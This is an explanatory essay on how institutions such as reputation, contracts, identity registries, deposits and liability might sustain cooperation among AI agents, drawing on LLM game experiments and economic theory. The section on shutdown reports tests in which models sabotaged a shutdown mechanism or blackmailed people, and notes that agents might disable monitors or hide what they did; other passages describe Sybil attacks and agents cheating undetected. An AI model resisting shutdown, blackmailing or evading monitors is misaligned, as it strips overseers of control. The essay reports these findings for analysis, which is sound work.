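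The high score for contracts depends on the software enforcing them perfectly, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' model. The experiment therefore measured whether models can write and accept a good contract, but could not test whether they would keep one.

### Why selection raised the scores

The last column of the table gives the results of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of all six models. At each of a thousand steps, they multiplied each model's share by e raised to one-tenth of its average earnings, then rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. If two models each have half the population, and one earns 2 points while the other earns 1, the first model's share rises to 52.5% after one step. If the gap in earnings stays the same, its share passes 99% within fifty steps.

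Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out and the score fell. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, models that defected or misunderstood the rules earned less and became less common. The remaining models cooperated with each other almost all the time. Claude sometimes gave away too much under contracts, but this usually mattered less once GPT-4o and Qwen had become rare.

Cooperation rose from 0.59 to 0.99 because some of the six models already cooperated well with each other under repeated play and earned the most, not because any model learned to cooperate during the process. The calculation assumes that users can see which models do better and can easily switch. It also requires knowing what each model earns against every other, which the researchers could not work out for the reputation games, where one player meets many partners in turn. It therefore remains unknown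 whether selection would also increase cooperation in those games.

### Good records that earned little

Reputation was the least effective of the mechanisms. The models punished partners who had defected in the previous round by defecting against them 80 to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

Suppose that partners in the game with the caps look only at the previous round. Giving a cap loses the giver 1 now, and there is an 80% chance of another round, in which a gift from the next partner would be worth 2. A good record makes up for the loss only if it raises the chance of receiving that gift by at least 1/(0.8 × 2), or 62.5 percentage points. If defectors never receive gifts, players with good records must receive them in at least 62.5% of their meetings. If defectors receive gifts 20% of the time, players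 with good records must receive them at least 82.5% of the time.

The comparison with newcomers may not show that the models preferred strangers to partners with a good record. Players lacked a history only in the first round, and the models may have become less cooperative as the game went on, whatever their partners had done. The models' written explanations do suggest little concern with rewarding good behaviour. A second language model sorted these explanations by type and found some appeals to reciprocity in repeated play but none in the reputation games, where 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other players would do.

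The models scored lower when they could also see whom a partner had defected against, although this information should help them tell cheats from punishers. They also cooperated more in the reputation games when another round was less likely, although that should weaken the incentive to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. If so, a short summary of a partner's conduct might help more than a full record.

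### When reputation did help

Another experiment, reported in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to that idea. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short judgement of its partner and gave it a score between −1 and 1. It also judged its own reputation, could gossip about the partner to others, and decided whether to stay connected to the partner for future games.

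The researchers removed parts of this system to see which mattered. The table gives the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. In the energy game, agents decided whether to join a voluntary programme to save electricity. In the investment game, one agent entrusted money to another, who had promised to share the proceeds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
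|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own judgements. In the energy game, about 90% of the gossip was praise, so agents rarely learned from it who was free-riding.

The agents in Ren's experiment differed from Tewolde's in ways that could explain the better result. They could avoid partners they distrusted, much as Greif's merchants refused to hire a known cheat, whereas the software assigned partners to Tewolde's players. A defector in Ren's experiment could therefore lose all its partners, and cooperators ended up in clusters, dealing mostly with each other. An agent could also act on its own written verdict instead of having to interpret a list of past moves.

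The instructions differed too. Ren and colleagues told some of the agents to care about the group, while Tewolde told every model to maximise its own points. Ren's agents also had to consider their own reputation after each meeting, which may have reminded them to behave well. Ren's experiment did not test reputation without partner choice, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the threat of exclusion and how much from the reminder.

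### Agreeing on a norm

In a shared fishery, agents have to agree on how much fishing is too much before anyone can build a reputation for restraint. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, made this harder by not telling the agents how their catch would affect the fish or their own earnings, so the agents had to learn this from experience. Each round, they chose how hard to fish and could pay to punish another agent. They could also see how some of the others were doing, and they voted on a group norm written in ordinary language.

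The researchers measured how many rounds each group survived, up to 50, before the fish ran out or an agent starved. They then took away the vote, the information about others, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could only see how others were doing lasted only slightly longer, 17.6 rounds, since agents could end up copying whoever had overfished most successfully. Groups that could only vote on a norm lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 when the agents started with selfish instructions.

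The benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other models in that test. In a rich environment, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often reached the 50-round limit because it kept adjusting the norm to what it observed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled early on cautious norms and usually lasted about 30 rounds. Groups of smaller models with altruistic instructions sometimes starved because they caught too little.

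These results are stronger evidence for agreement than for sanctions. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only in a separate simulation, where agents followed fixed formulas. Cooperation declined faster without punishment, but the formulas already specified how agents would react to one another. The language models always had the option to punish, so nobody knows whether they would have done as well without it. The norm may have helped mainly because it let every agent know roughly how much to catch. Likewise, in Alsobay and colleagues' experiments with people, communication was the feature most closely associated with the benefit of punishment.

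### Laws that agents write as code

Agents can ignore a norm stated in ordinary language. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) instead let agents make binding rules in a system called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents fish from a lake for up to twelve rounds. After each catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and it drops out permanently if they run out.

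After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose one law as a short computer program. The software first runs the law on a copy of the lake and reports its effects. If a majority then votes for the law, it takes effect and runs every round. Laws can limit catches, fine or exile agents, or move savings between them.

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times each. A run succeeded if the group reached the twelfth round without anyone starving, and exile did not count as starving.

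| | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty: the lake can supply 50 units a round and the group needs 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shortage: supply falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severe shortage: supply falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under plenty, 21 of 40 runs succeeded without laws and 30 of 40 with them. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons between groups with and without laws, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance. Correcting for this raises the figure to 21%, too high to rule out chance. Five of the eight models did better with laws under plenty, and one did worse.

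Even if the gain is real, it may not come from fear of penalties. Almost half of all the proposals were catch limits, which the software could apply directly. If the software prevents an agent from taking more than ten fish, no penalty is needed to deter it from taking eleven. Part of the lawmaking therefore changed the game by limiting what agents could do, which made deterrence less important.

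### Proposing exile and voting it down

In the severe shortage, the lake could eventually feed only four agents, since 4 × 7 = 28. The group had to exile someone, live on savings or let someone starve. Agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. The table covers 2,171 proposals from all three environments.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
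| Help for poorer agents | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, where the report before the vote named the victim | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Only about six of the roughly 370 laws that named a victim passed. Self-interest explains part of this. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own exile laws 85% of the time when the report named another agent, but only 3% of the time when the report named Qwen. But agents also rarely supported laws that would have spared them. Many of the laws were also drastic. In the severe shortage, 91 of the 118 laws that named victims would have removed two or more agents at once, although a full lake could have fed four.

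Rehm then took one exile law from an earlier run and asked the models to vote on it under different conditions. When the law would exile a named agent at once, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When it would exile someone only in a later round, and the report named nobody, support rose to 54.7%. Two-thirds of the voters who saw a summary of this delayed version mentioned the exile in their explanations, so the models mostly understood it. When the report named the agent who would later be exiled, support fell to 32.6%.

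Agents in this setting can exile a victim who has done nothing wrong, so exile is not always a sanction. The models' votes partly reflected this difference. In a separate set of votes, Rehm added a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the law provided. This note lowered support for exiling another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the victim would not survive lowered it by only 10. The models may therefore be more willing to punish an offender through a fair procedure than these results suggest, but Rehm did not test that directly.

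Three changes to the severe shortage show how much the vote limited success. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the success rate from 2.5% to 15%, though that increase could be due to chance. Turning on extended reasoning raised it to 27.5%, and all eleven successful groups shrank their membership. A common fund of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, but ten of those eleven groups kept all five members because they could pass laws to share the fund.

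The result for reasoning seems to contradict Guzman Piedrahita's, perhaps because the two games reward different things. In the public goods game, an agent that thinks carefully about its own earnings finds that it earns more by free-riding. In a shrinking fishery, it may find that everyone will starve unless the group acts, and it can propose a law that binds everyone, including itself. Better reasoning could therefore reduce cooperation where the rules reward defection and increase it where agents can change the rules. The studies also used different models and prompts, which might explain the difference instead.

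### Points in a prompt

In all of these experiments on language models, the software recorded which agent had done what, applied each penalty to the right agent and prevented agents from returning under new names. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled the names that agents saw every round, so agents could not build reputations with each other, but punishments still reached the right agents. The experimenters had therefore removed most of the difficulty of making *p* high enough to satisfy *pF* ≥ *g*.

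The penalty *F* was artificial too. The models lost points, tokens or simulated fish, and these losses affected their choices only as far as the prompt or their training made them matter. GPT-4o contributed more than two-thirds of its tokens when Guzman Piedrahita's prompts gave it no goal. In Tewolde's one-round public goods game, with a prompt to maximise its own points, it free-rode about 80% of the time. The games differed in other ways, including the option to sanction, but the instruction probably explains some of the gap.

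Rehm found that in the severe shortage, models given a sentence about duty to the community accepted their own removal in 91% of votes. When the sentence instead told them to act in their own interest, they accepted removal in 2.5% of votes, with the law and the state of the lake unchanged. Changing that one sentence had a larger effect than most of the institutions in these experiments, and in practice the principal usually writes it.

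A model trained on thousands of discussions of the prisoner's dilemma may repeat a textbook strategy without responding to the penalty it faces. Tewolde and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with neutral labels, and Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs, but neither change makes the game wholly new to a model.

The findings may also become outdated quickly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their tests between January and March 2025, and even the models in Rehm's September 2026 study are no longer the most capable available. Behaviour has already changed between generations. Without any mechanism, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of Tewolde's games, while the newer models nearly always defected. But the newer models did better than GPT-4o under mediation and contracts, so they may need institutions more and be better able to use them.

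## Can an artificial agent be given a lasting identity and an honest record?

In the experiments on language models, every penalty reached the right agent and stayed with it. In an open market, an operator can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. It can also use many names at once, delete bad ratings, or buy a name with a good record from someone leaving the market. People did all of this online before AI agents could trade, so most of the theory comes from online markets and computer networks.

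### What a free name costs everyone else

In the 1990s a woman falsely claimed in an online support group that she had an eating disorder. When members found her out and expelled her, she joined other groups with new stories. After a similar deception in a group for parents of premature babies, members began to check who people were, and their suspicion put off some newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that such suspicion is unavoidable wherever people can freely change their names.

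Traders in their model meet a random partner each round and play a game with the same incentives as the caps. Suppose a tenth of them leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the past behavior recorded under each name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat who has changed his name. If traders trusted newcomers, anyone could keep his cap, take a new name and be trusted again.

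Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer gives his cap to any established trader he meets, and the established trader keeps his own with probability *q*. A cheat gains 1 today. If he returns under a new name, there is a 90% chance that his partner is established, and paying dues then leaves him with 0 instead of 2. He also misses the chance to collect dues himself, worth 1, from the one partner in ten who is new. Since he has a 90% chance of still being in the market, cheating does not pay when

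0.9 × *q* × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) ≥ 1, or *q* ≥ 0.585.

Established traders must therefore take dues from newcomers almost 60% of the time, although nearly all the newcomers are honest. With each payment, the newcomer loses 2 and the established trader gains only 1. On average, a trader loses about half a unit over his time in the market, or 5% of what he would have gained from ten rounds of cooperation.

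If nobody made mistakes, traders could avoid this waste by distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. But in a market of 1,000 traders who each press the wrong key 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 is free of mistakes, so newcomers would still be distrusted in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than dues. To deter cheating, an established name must be worth enough more than a new one, and the least wasteful way to create that difference is to move earnings from newcomers to established traders.

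### The ceiling on a reputational penalty

The same reasoning limits any penalty that works only through reputation. Let *W* be what an agent expects to earn under its good name, *N* what it would earn under a new one, and *k* the price of the new name. However harshly others treat the old name, the agent can start again and make *N* − *k*. The most it can lose is therefore

*F* ≤ *W* − (*N* − *k*) = *k* + (*W* − *N*).

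The difference *W* − *N* is the newcomer's dues, broadly defined to include lower prices, slower payment and work lost to better-known rivals. A reputational penalty cannot exceed the cost of replacing the identity.

Suppose an agent can gain $300 by cheating a customer, and the cheat has a 60% chance of being entered in its record. The condition *pF* ≥ *g* then requires a penalty of at least $500. If registration costs $20 and a new agent earns $30 less than an established one on each of its first eight jobs, replacing the name costs only $260, so the operator will cheat and re-register. To deter this, customers would have to underpay newcomers for sixteen jobs, and every honest newcomer would lose the same $500.

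An entry fee could replace the dues without waste, since somebody receives the money. But people differ in how much a fee hurts them. In Friedman and Resnick's example, wealthy traders mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor traders do. A fee large enough to cancel a wealthy trader's gain of 1 therefore feels like a loss of 100 to a poor trader, who could gain only about 10 from a lifetime of honest trade. That fee keeps the poor trader out, and a slightly lower one would fail to deter wealthy traders.

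Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once for a given market. They explain the procedure with carbon paper:

1. A trader writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside.
2. An intermediary checks the signature and confirms that she has not asked before.
3. The intermediary signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
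4. She opens the envelope and shows other traders the signed letter.

Cryptography can do the same with digital keys. The intermediary does not learn which pseudonym belongs to which person, but everyone knows that each person has only one. Traders can then trust holders of these pseudonyms from the start and refuse to cooperate with anybody else. But the scheme works only if the intermediary can recognise a person who comes back.

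### One party behind many names

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur concluded that computers in a large network cannot do without such an intermediary if they know each other only through messages. Two strangers can show that they are different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. This limits an attacker to as many identities as its resources can support, but an attacker with fifty times the minimum computing power can still pose as fifty parties. If the puzzles come one after another, even a weak computer can solve them all and collect any number of identities.

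Letting members vouch for newcomers does not stop one attacker from acquiring many names. Suppose a network of 1,000 honest members admits anyone whom 20 existing members have checked. If members do their checks at different times, one ordinary computer can pass the checks of the first 20 under one name, the next 20 under another, and so on, until it has 50 names. Once an attacker controls 20 accepted names, it can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.

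A Sybil attack can also corrupt a record without deleting anything. An agent with ten bad ratings from ten customers it cheated can create ninety accounts to praise it, making its ratings 90% positive. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a US criminal case against a man accused of generating music with software and streaming it from fake accounts to collect millions of dollars in royalties.

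According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely. But Douceur did not say how the certifier should ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive, and cancel lost or stolen identities. Requiring a fee or a puzzle for each identity is cheaper, but it favours whoever has the most money or computers, as Friedman and Resnick's entry fee did.

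### Deleting the bad ratings

An agent with only one name can still tamper with its record. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies traders who can erase the rating from any meeting. Partners see the remaining ratings but not how many meetings a trader has had. Pei's example is restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad reviews.

Suppose traders play with the caps and value next round's earnings at 0.9 of this round's. A trader can always earn 1 a round by keeping, which is worth 10 in total, and nobody can earn more than 3 a round, which is worth 30. He loses 1 today by giving, so he gives only if the good rating raises his future total by at least 1/0.9, or 1.11. His future total never falls, because he can erase any rating that would lower it, so it can rise by 1.11 at most 18 times between 10 and 30. After that, he has no reason to give again. If he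 stays in the market for 1,000 rounds on average, he gives in fewer than 2% of them.

Pei proves that very long-lived traders almost always defect, even if they are extremely patient. This reverses the usual lesson of repeated games, that a longer future makes cooperation easier. Traders with medium lifespans can sustain some cooperation if giving loses them less against a partner who keeps than against one who gives. Juniors, who have never given, then give to seniors, who have given at least once and now keep against everyone. When traders live too long, the market fills with seniors, and a junior gains little by becoming one. With the caps, giving loses 1 against either kind of partner, and cooperation fails at every lifespan, apart from equilibria that small private differences in payoffs might upset.

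Friedman and Resnick's traders could either keep or abandon their whole record, and they still cooperated most of the time. Letting agents remove single entries can therefore do more damage than letting them change names. Pei reports that in one study only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although far more customers told the researchers or customer service that they were dissatisfied.

The result depends on partners not knowing how often an agent has traded. If a registry numbered each deal before it began, a deleted rating would leave a gap that customers could treat as a bad sign. Complete records also have drawbacks. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach of contract should blacklist an agent forever. They also note that if nobody erases old records, customers may all choose the few agents with long, favourable ones, leaving equally good newcomers without work.

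### Buying a good name

An operator about to shut down its agent has little reason to keep customers happy unless it can sell the agent's name. If cheating in the last week would earn the operator $2,000 but lower the price of the name from $5,000 to $500, it does better to stay honest. Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, finds that when owners can sell their firm's name, old owners have as much incentive to work hard as young ones.

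The drawback is that the buyer of a name may be worse than the seller. In Tadelis's model, able owners cannot outbid less able ones for good names, so a good name does not reliably show how able its owner is. Tadelis finds that letting customers see when a name has been sold can make people worse off overall. When customers cannot see the sales, as in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), owners trade names in every equilibrium. The price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so owners still stand to lose money if they fail.

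If names can be traded, a cheat can also replace a bad name by buying an established one. If an established name sells for less than a newcomer would lose in dues, the reputational penalty for cheating cannot exceed that price. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether AI agents should be able to trade their records.

### Copies, forks and replacements

A firm can change its owner or staff, but it cannot be copied a hundred times in minutes, as an agent can. An operator can also split one agent into versions that develop differently, known as forks, or merge several agents into one. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want an identity system that can follow an agent's ancestry, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

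Copying can defeat a penalty that would deter a single agent. Suppose a good name is worth $500 and cheating one customer gains $300. Even if detection is certain, an operator can run a hundred copies under the name and have all of them cheat before the first complaint arrives. The operator gains $30,000 and loses a name worth $500. If every copy has to start with a blank record instead, an honest operator who needs a hundred copies has to accept a newcomer's disadvantages a hundred times. One compromise would be to let copies share a record but limit how much business they can have open together at any time. Mergers need a rule too, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise merge into one with a good record and take its name.

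An operator can replace the language model behind a well-rated shopping agent without changing the agent's name or telling anyone. The operator may still behave well to keep the old ratings, but customers can no longer rely on them to judge how competent the agent is.

How serious these problems are depends on what the identity attaches to.

| Identity attaches to | What the record describes | What a sanction reaches | How to escape it |
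|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) | Habits that all copies share | Every copy, including those of honest users | Alter the weights slightly |
| A running instance | What one user's agent did with its instructions, memory and tools | That one program | Start another copy |
| The deployer, which runs the agents | The conduct of all its agents | The company's licence, money and customers | Set up a new company |
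| The principal | What this person or firm uses agents for | The principal's money, or its right to use agents | Use someone else's identity |

Withdrawing a model because one user ran a scam with it would punish thousands of other users, while stopping the instance would barely affect the scammer. But if the model itself tends to deceive customers, pursuing users one at a time does not remove the cause. An identity system therefore needs to record several of these links. The lasting part should be tied to the deployer or the principal, who cannot copy themselves and have something to lose. Others can use the instance's identifier to find which program to stop, and the model's version to judge whether old ratings still apply.

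### Number plates for agents

Chan and colleagues propose a system of this kind. It begins with identity binding, in which someone verifies a person or company and links it to an agent. The agent's phone calls could then carry a tag that leads to whoever controls the agent. The link may include others who share responsibility, such as a manager who reviews the agent's work or an insurer. Next, auditors or other parties issue certificates about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. The agent's ID holds these certificates and a unique number for the running instance. If the agent splits a harmful task among helpers it creates, the ID can connect them to the agent.

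Existing logins provide some identification. A bank knows which customer's account an agent is using, but its login works only at that bank and does not help two agents identify each other when they deal directly. An internet address is even less reliable, because it can change and several users can share it.

A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. A certifier of agents would also face the problem that nobody can yet give firm guarantees about how a language model will behave.

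Hadfield's public register would rely on law, including a requirement that customers check the register. The legislature would have to decide who is responsible for an agent, such as its user or the developer of its model. The state could remove an agent from the register for breaking the law or lacking the required training.

In August 2026 Hadfield, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu published a lighter design, which came out of a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. It would work as follows:

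1. The agent signs up with a third-party registry, which links it to its principal.
2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, it means little by itself but allows the registry to trace the owner.
3. The registry also holds a profile of the agent. This lists the models it runs on, its provider and test results, what it may do and who authorised it, and the identity of its principal.
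4. Anyone dealing with the agent decides how much to check. A shop selling $40 of paper might ignore identity, while a seller of AI chips might ask for proof that the agent can spend $400,000.
5. If the agent causes harm, the registry or a neutral data holder reveals the principal through due legal process.

Hadfield and colleagues say this needs no new law or public body, because industry could begin with existing and proposed standards. That makes it easier to start than the public register. But checking is optional, and a seller who checks bears the delay while other sellers share the benefit of driving out cheats. This is second-order free-riding again, and a legal duty to check would address it.

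The identifiers also create a problem for reputation. In existing identity systems, "pairwise" means each business sees a different identifier for the same customer, so businesses cannot combine what they know. If agents' identifiers work this way, ten victims of one agent will see ten unrelated names. A court could still trace the principal, but customers could not warn each other unless the registry collected their complaints and published a shared record. The proposal does not describe such a record, so it does more for legal accountability than for reputation.

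Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, warn that an operator could keep an agent's skills and money while discarding the name that carries its penalties. They would give each agent "soulbound" credentials, digital tokens that it cannot transfer. This would stop open trade in names and so remove the good incentives that Tadelis found in that trade. It would not stop an operator from creating a second agent with a clean credential, unless both credentials led to the same principal.

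### What exists in 2026

None of these designs was in general use by late August 2026. Hadfield and colleagues wrote that many protocols and standards were in early development, and that the infrastructure to identify, track and control agents was still missing. Chaffer and colleagues describe technical demonstrations in which agents prove that they control their own identifiers. Such a proof shows that the same key holder has returned, but not that the holder has only one key or that a court could find the holder.

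Agents are spreading faster than the means to identify them. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report from the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, though much of this comes from ordinary software. They also discuss an attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was eventually traced to OpenAI, a large company that could expect to be questioned, but a criminal who hid his tracks would be much harder to find.

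### Privacy, exclusion and agents that never register

A registry that records who is behind each agent would be valuable to thieves and oppressive governments. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use leaked activity logs to find agents worth hijacking. Defenders can answer that a lasting identity does not have to be a real name. Moore (2018) distinguishes durability, how hard an identity is to acquire or change, from connectedness, how far it links a person's conduct in different settings. A reputation requires durability within one market, without requiring a bookshop's customers to know what the owner's agent asked a clinic. This answers much of the objection, but somebody must still guard the link to the real person if courts are to use it.

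Identity checks can also exclude people. Those without accepted documents could not register an agent, and small firms would find fees and audits harder to bear than large ones. Hadfield and colleagues would vary the requirements with the risk, just as a bank asks for identification to open an account but a shop does not ask for it from a customer paying cash. This helps with small purchases, but it does less for a poor trader who wants to enter a high-stakes market, where the fee or deposit must be large enough to deter rich cheats.

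The hardest case is an agent that never registers. A criminal has no reason to sign up, and an agent without a human principal might run on poorly monitored computers. Friedman and Resnick proposed that traders refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks a trusted name, so that there is no advantage in staying unregistered. This can work where registered agents can supply whatever customers want. It fails against an attacker trying to break into a computer system, who doesn't need a partner's consent.

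An unregistered agent may also pose as a person. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents where websites could require identification, with faster access to encourage agents to use them. But the tests that websites use to tell people from software are unreliable. If these tests keep failing, a website that wants to shut out unregistered agents will have to ask people for proof of identity too.

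## What can be taken from an artificial agent, and who bears the penalty?

A victim of fraud can use a registry to find out which agent committed it, but still needs something to take from that agent. A court can jail a human swindler or seize his house. An artificial agent has no body to jail, and the money it spends usually belongs to somebody else. A penalty therefore has to change the agent's conduct in some other way or fall on a person behind it.

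### Three ways a penalty can change conduct

Say a shop uses an agent to order stock through an online marketplace. The agent can gain $100 for the shop by falsely claiming that a delivery arrived damaged, and the marketplace catches one false claim in five. A penalty might reduce these claims by deterring the agent, by removing agents that make them, or by giving the shop's owner a reason to take more care.

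A penalty deters an agent only if the agent knows about the penalty beforehand, can tell that a false claim might trigger it, and pursues something the penalty would reduce. An agent told to maximise the shop's profit has a reason to avoid a fine the shop pays. It has no such reason to avoid losing its marketplace account if the owner can open another for free. In Rehm's fishery, one sentence in the prompt largely determined whether models accepted their own removal, so whoever writes the prompt may also determine whether a penalty deters.

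If shops drop agents that incur fines, or developers retrain them, this selection can make false claims rarer even if no agent foresees a fine. It works only if shops can see which agents incur the fines and the replacements behave differently. Selection also favours agents that cheat without getting caught. Suppose 100 agents make crude false claims and 100 make subtle ones, and each month the marketplace catches and removes half of the crude cheats and 5% of the subtle ones. After six months, about two crude cheats and 74 subtle ones remain. Retraining may likewise teach an agent to hide its false claims better. Because selection starts only after somebody has suffered harm, it is better suited to small, frequent frauds than to a single disaster.

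If the owner has to pay, the agent's goals matter much less, because the owner can limit the refunds the agent may claim or check its claims before they go out. This requires that a court can find the owner, that the owner has money, and that some affordable precaution exists. If no precaution helps, liability can still lead the owner to stop using the agent. It can also compensate the victim, which deterrence and selection do not do by themselves.

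### Exclusion, licences and shutdown

The marketplace could expel the agent. If returning under a new name is cheap and easy, the threat of expulsion does little to deter it. But expulsion does stop an agent that cannot return from making more false claims there, even if the threat never deterred it.

Banks and payment companies could exclude an agent from much more than one marketplace. Hadfield and colleagues discuss procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents and limits on agents' transactions. They worry that strict limits would push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where payments are irreversible and there is little oversight. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. That would help if an agent turned to crime on its own, but not if its owner told it to use cryptocurrency.

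A regulator could also take away an agent's licence. Hadfield and Koh think agents may need special training and something like an occupational licence to work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. If the licence takes months of expensive testing to get, the owner cannot quickly replace it, so losing it is a serious penalty. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Delaware act that took effect in April 2026 prevents any nonhuman entity from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant. If a clinic's agent gives dangerous advice there, a regulator can withdraw such a licence only from a human.

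Shutdown, seemingly the most severe penalty, can deter only an agent that expects to achieve less of what it pursues if someone turns it off. For most software, it is just the end of a task. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests don't show why the models resisted. But if an agent does act to avoid shutdown, the threat gives it a reason to behave and also a reason to disable its monitors or hide what it has done. Shutdown is therefore more reliable for stopping harm than for deterring it, and only if the agent cannot prevent the shutdown.

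### A deposit the agent can forfeit

The marketplace could instead ask the shop for a deposit and keep it if the agent makes a false claim. The gain *g* is 100 and the chance of being caught, *p*, is 0.2. The condition *pF* ≥ *g* then gives

*F* ≥ 100 / 0.2 = 500.

With a deposit of $500, the shop gains $100 from a false claim but loses $100 of its deposit on average, so the claim is no longer profitable. With a deposit of $400, the shop loses only $80 on average and still makes $20. This assumes that the shop keeps the $100 even when the marketplace catches the claim. If the marketplace also takes the $100 back, the shop keeps it only 80% of the time, and a deposit of $400 is enough to remove the profit.

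An agent can also make many claims before the marketplace checks any of them. Suppose a shop gains $1,000 from ten false claims. If the marketplace checks each one independently, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one, so the shop loses about $446 of its $500 deposit on average and still makes a profit. The deposit would have to be about $1,120 to remove that profit, unless the marketplace limited how many claims an agent could have open at once.

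Mistakes also raise the required deposit. If the marketplace wrongly treats 5% of honest claims as false, the condition (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *g* requires a deposit of 100 / 0.15, or about $667. An honest shop then loses an average of $33 per claim. Even without mistakes, the shop can't use the money while the marketplace holds it, which must be until the complaint period for the last order ends. At 6% interest, a $500 deposit costs the shop $30 a year.

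The marketplace holds the deposit before anybody cheats, so it can collect the penalty without finding the owner or going to court. That makes deposits practical for modest, repeated transactions, but much less practical against rare frauds with large gains. If an agent could gain $10,000 with a 1% chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to be $1 million, which would exclude nearly every honest shop.

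### The judgment-proof problem

Without a deposit, the victim's compensation depends on what the offender owns when the court rules. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed cases where the offender owns too little to pay, which he called the judgment-proof problem. A party that owns $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court orders it to pay $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 does nothing to deter it.

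The problem affects precautions as well as deliberate cheating. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing $10,000 of damage in a year, and its owner can reduce the chance to 1% by paying $200 for regular checks. The checks prevent $400 of damage on average, so they are worth having. An owner with at least $10,000 would be liable for all of that damage, so he pays for the checks. But an owner with only $3,000 can't lose more than that, so the checks save him 4% of $3,000, or $120, and he does without them. The checks are worthwhile to an owner only if he has at least $5,000 to lose.

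Shavell also showed that such parties engage too much in risky activities because they don't bear the full cost. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because they would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The usual remedies are to require minimum assets, make insurance compulsory, or hold a richer party responsible as well.

An artificial agent that owns nothing cannot pay for the damage it causes, and its operator can limit how much victims collect by dividing its assets among several companies. An operator with $100,000 could spread its agents across ten companies with $10,000 each. If one agent causes $50,000 of damage, the victim can collect only $10,000 unless a court also holds the operator or its other companies liable.

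A richer party, such as the deployer or the developer, is often available to pay, but it isn't always the one who can prevent the harm. The shop's owner decides what the agent should do, the deployer decides which tools it can use and how much it can spend, and the developer influences whether it tends to lie. The owner has little reason to check the agent's claims if the developer has to pay for every false one, while the developer has less reason to fix a model that deceives the suppliers of thousands of shops if only the owner has to pay. Dividing the damages can give each party some reason to take care, though a court then has to work out how much each contributed to the harm.

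### A person who answers for everything

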